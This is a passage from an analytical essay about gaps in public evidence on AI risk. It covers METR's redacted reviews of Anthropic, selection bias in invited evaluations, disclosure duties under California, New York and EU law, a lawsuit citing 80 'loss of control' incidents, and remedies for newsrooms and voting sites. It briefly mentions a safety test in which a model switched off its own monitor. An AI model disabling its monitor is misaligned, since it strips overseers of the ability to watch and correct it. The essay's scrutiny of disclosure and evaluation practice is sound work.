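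Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, which outsiders could not have learned from the public report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

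Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

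His argument is strong if the danger lies in the speed of research, since publishing the methods could increase that danger. But a company could use the same argument to remove almost any evidence about why its research is speeding up. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what kinds are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

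The labor required limits how widely this approach can be used. The study took about half a year of one person's work to address one question at one company. Relying on invitations also creates a selection effect. Every review of a single company's models or safeguards that METR has listed since October 2025 concerns Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that never invites evaluators avoids critical reports of this kind, and a reader who counts such reports could wrongly conclude that it is safer.

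### What the law makes public

A law can require disclosure from companies that wouldn't volunteer it, but some of that information goes only to officials.

| Law | Made public | Shown to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A safety framework, and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments for each new frontier model | Reports of individual serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company |
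| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| The EU's AI Act | A summary of the content used in training | Technical documentation, including test results, on request, and reports of serious incidents with the most capable models |

California's law applies these duties to large developers. These companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so McCandlish's objection would come up there too. Confidential reports can still be useful, because an official who sees one can investigate or warn other companies. But they do little to help readers judge how often AI systems go wrong. California plans to publish anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, which could help if companies report consistently.

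Court cases can reveal more information. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure is an allegation, and it depends on what counts as an incident. If the court accepts it, readers will have a total to compare with the few cases that made headlines.

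These laws could also produce more documents without making the public record more representative. California's law would make the evidence on danger more complete, but companies could still choose which results on usefulness to publish. For example, the invented company that ran twenty tests and reported twelve might have to summarise the safety test in which the model switched off its monitor, which the public already knew about. It wouldn't have to publish the eight missing results, because a model that shows no improvement at office work isn't a catastrophic risk.

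### Newsrooms and voting sites

Editors could correct some of the remaining distortion by following up launch claims on a schedule. If they picked the claims at random, the results would also show how often such claims hold up, though the sample would have to be fairly large. In the earlier example, where 15 of 50 claims were wrong, a newsroom that checked five at random would have about a 15% chance of finding no wrong claims. If it checked 20, it would find six wrong ones on average. Checking that many would take a lot of reporting time, and in most cases reporters might find only that a product works roughly as promised.

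Expert briefing services are cheaper for newsrooms. Britain's Science Media Centre collects scientists' comments on breaking stories and sends them to reporters, who can then quote someone outside the company they are covering before their deadline. These comments could be useful to reporters who don't specialise in AI. But the service has to choose experts who are willing to answer quickly, and it could end up sending every newsroom comments from the same few people. A service could test whether its comments improve AI coverage by sending them for a random half of company announcements and comparing the articles about each half.

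Voting sites can hide the numbers that encourage people to follow the crowd. Hacker News doesn't show readers the scores of other people's comments, and Reddit lets a forum's moderators hide the scores of new comments for a time. The experiments on songs and economics papers give some reason to expect this to help.

However, hiding the score doesn't change the order of comments, so one with many early votes still appears near the top. Reddit moderators can also put comments in random order, which gives a late correction the same chance of being seen as any other comment. But in a discussion with 500 comments, most readers will stop long before they reach the correction.
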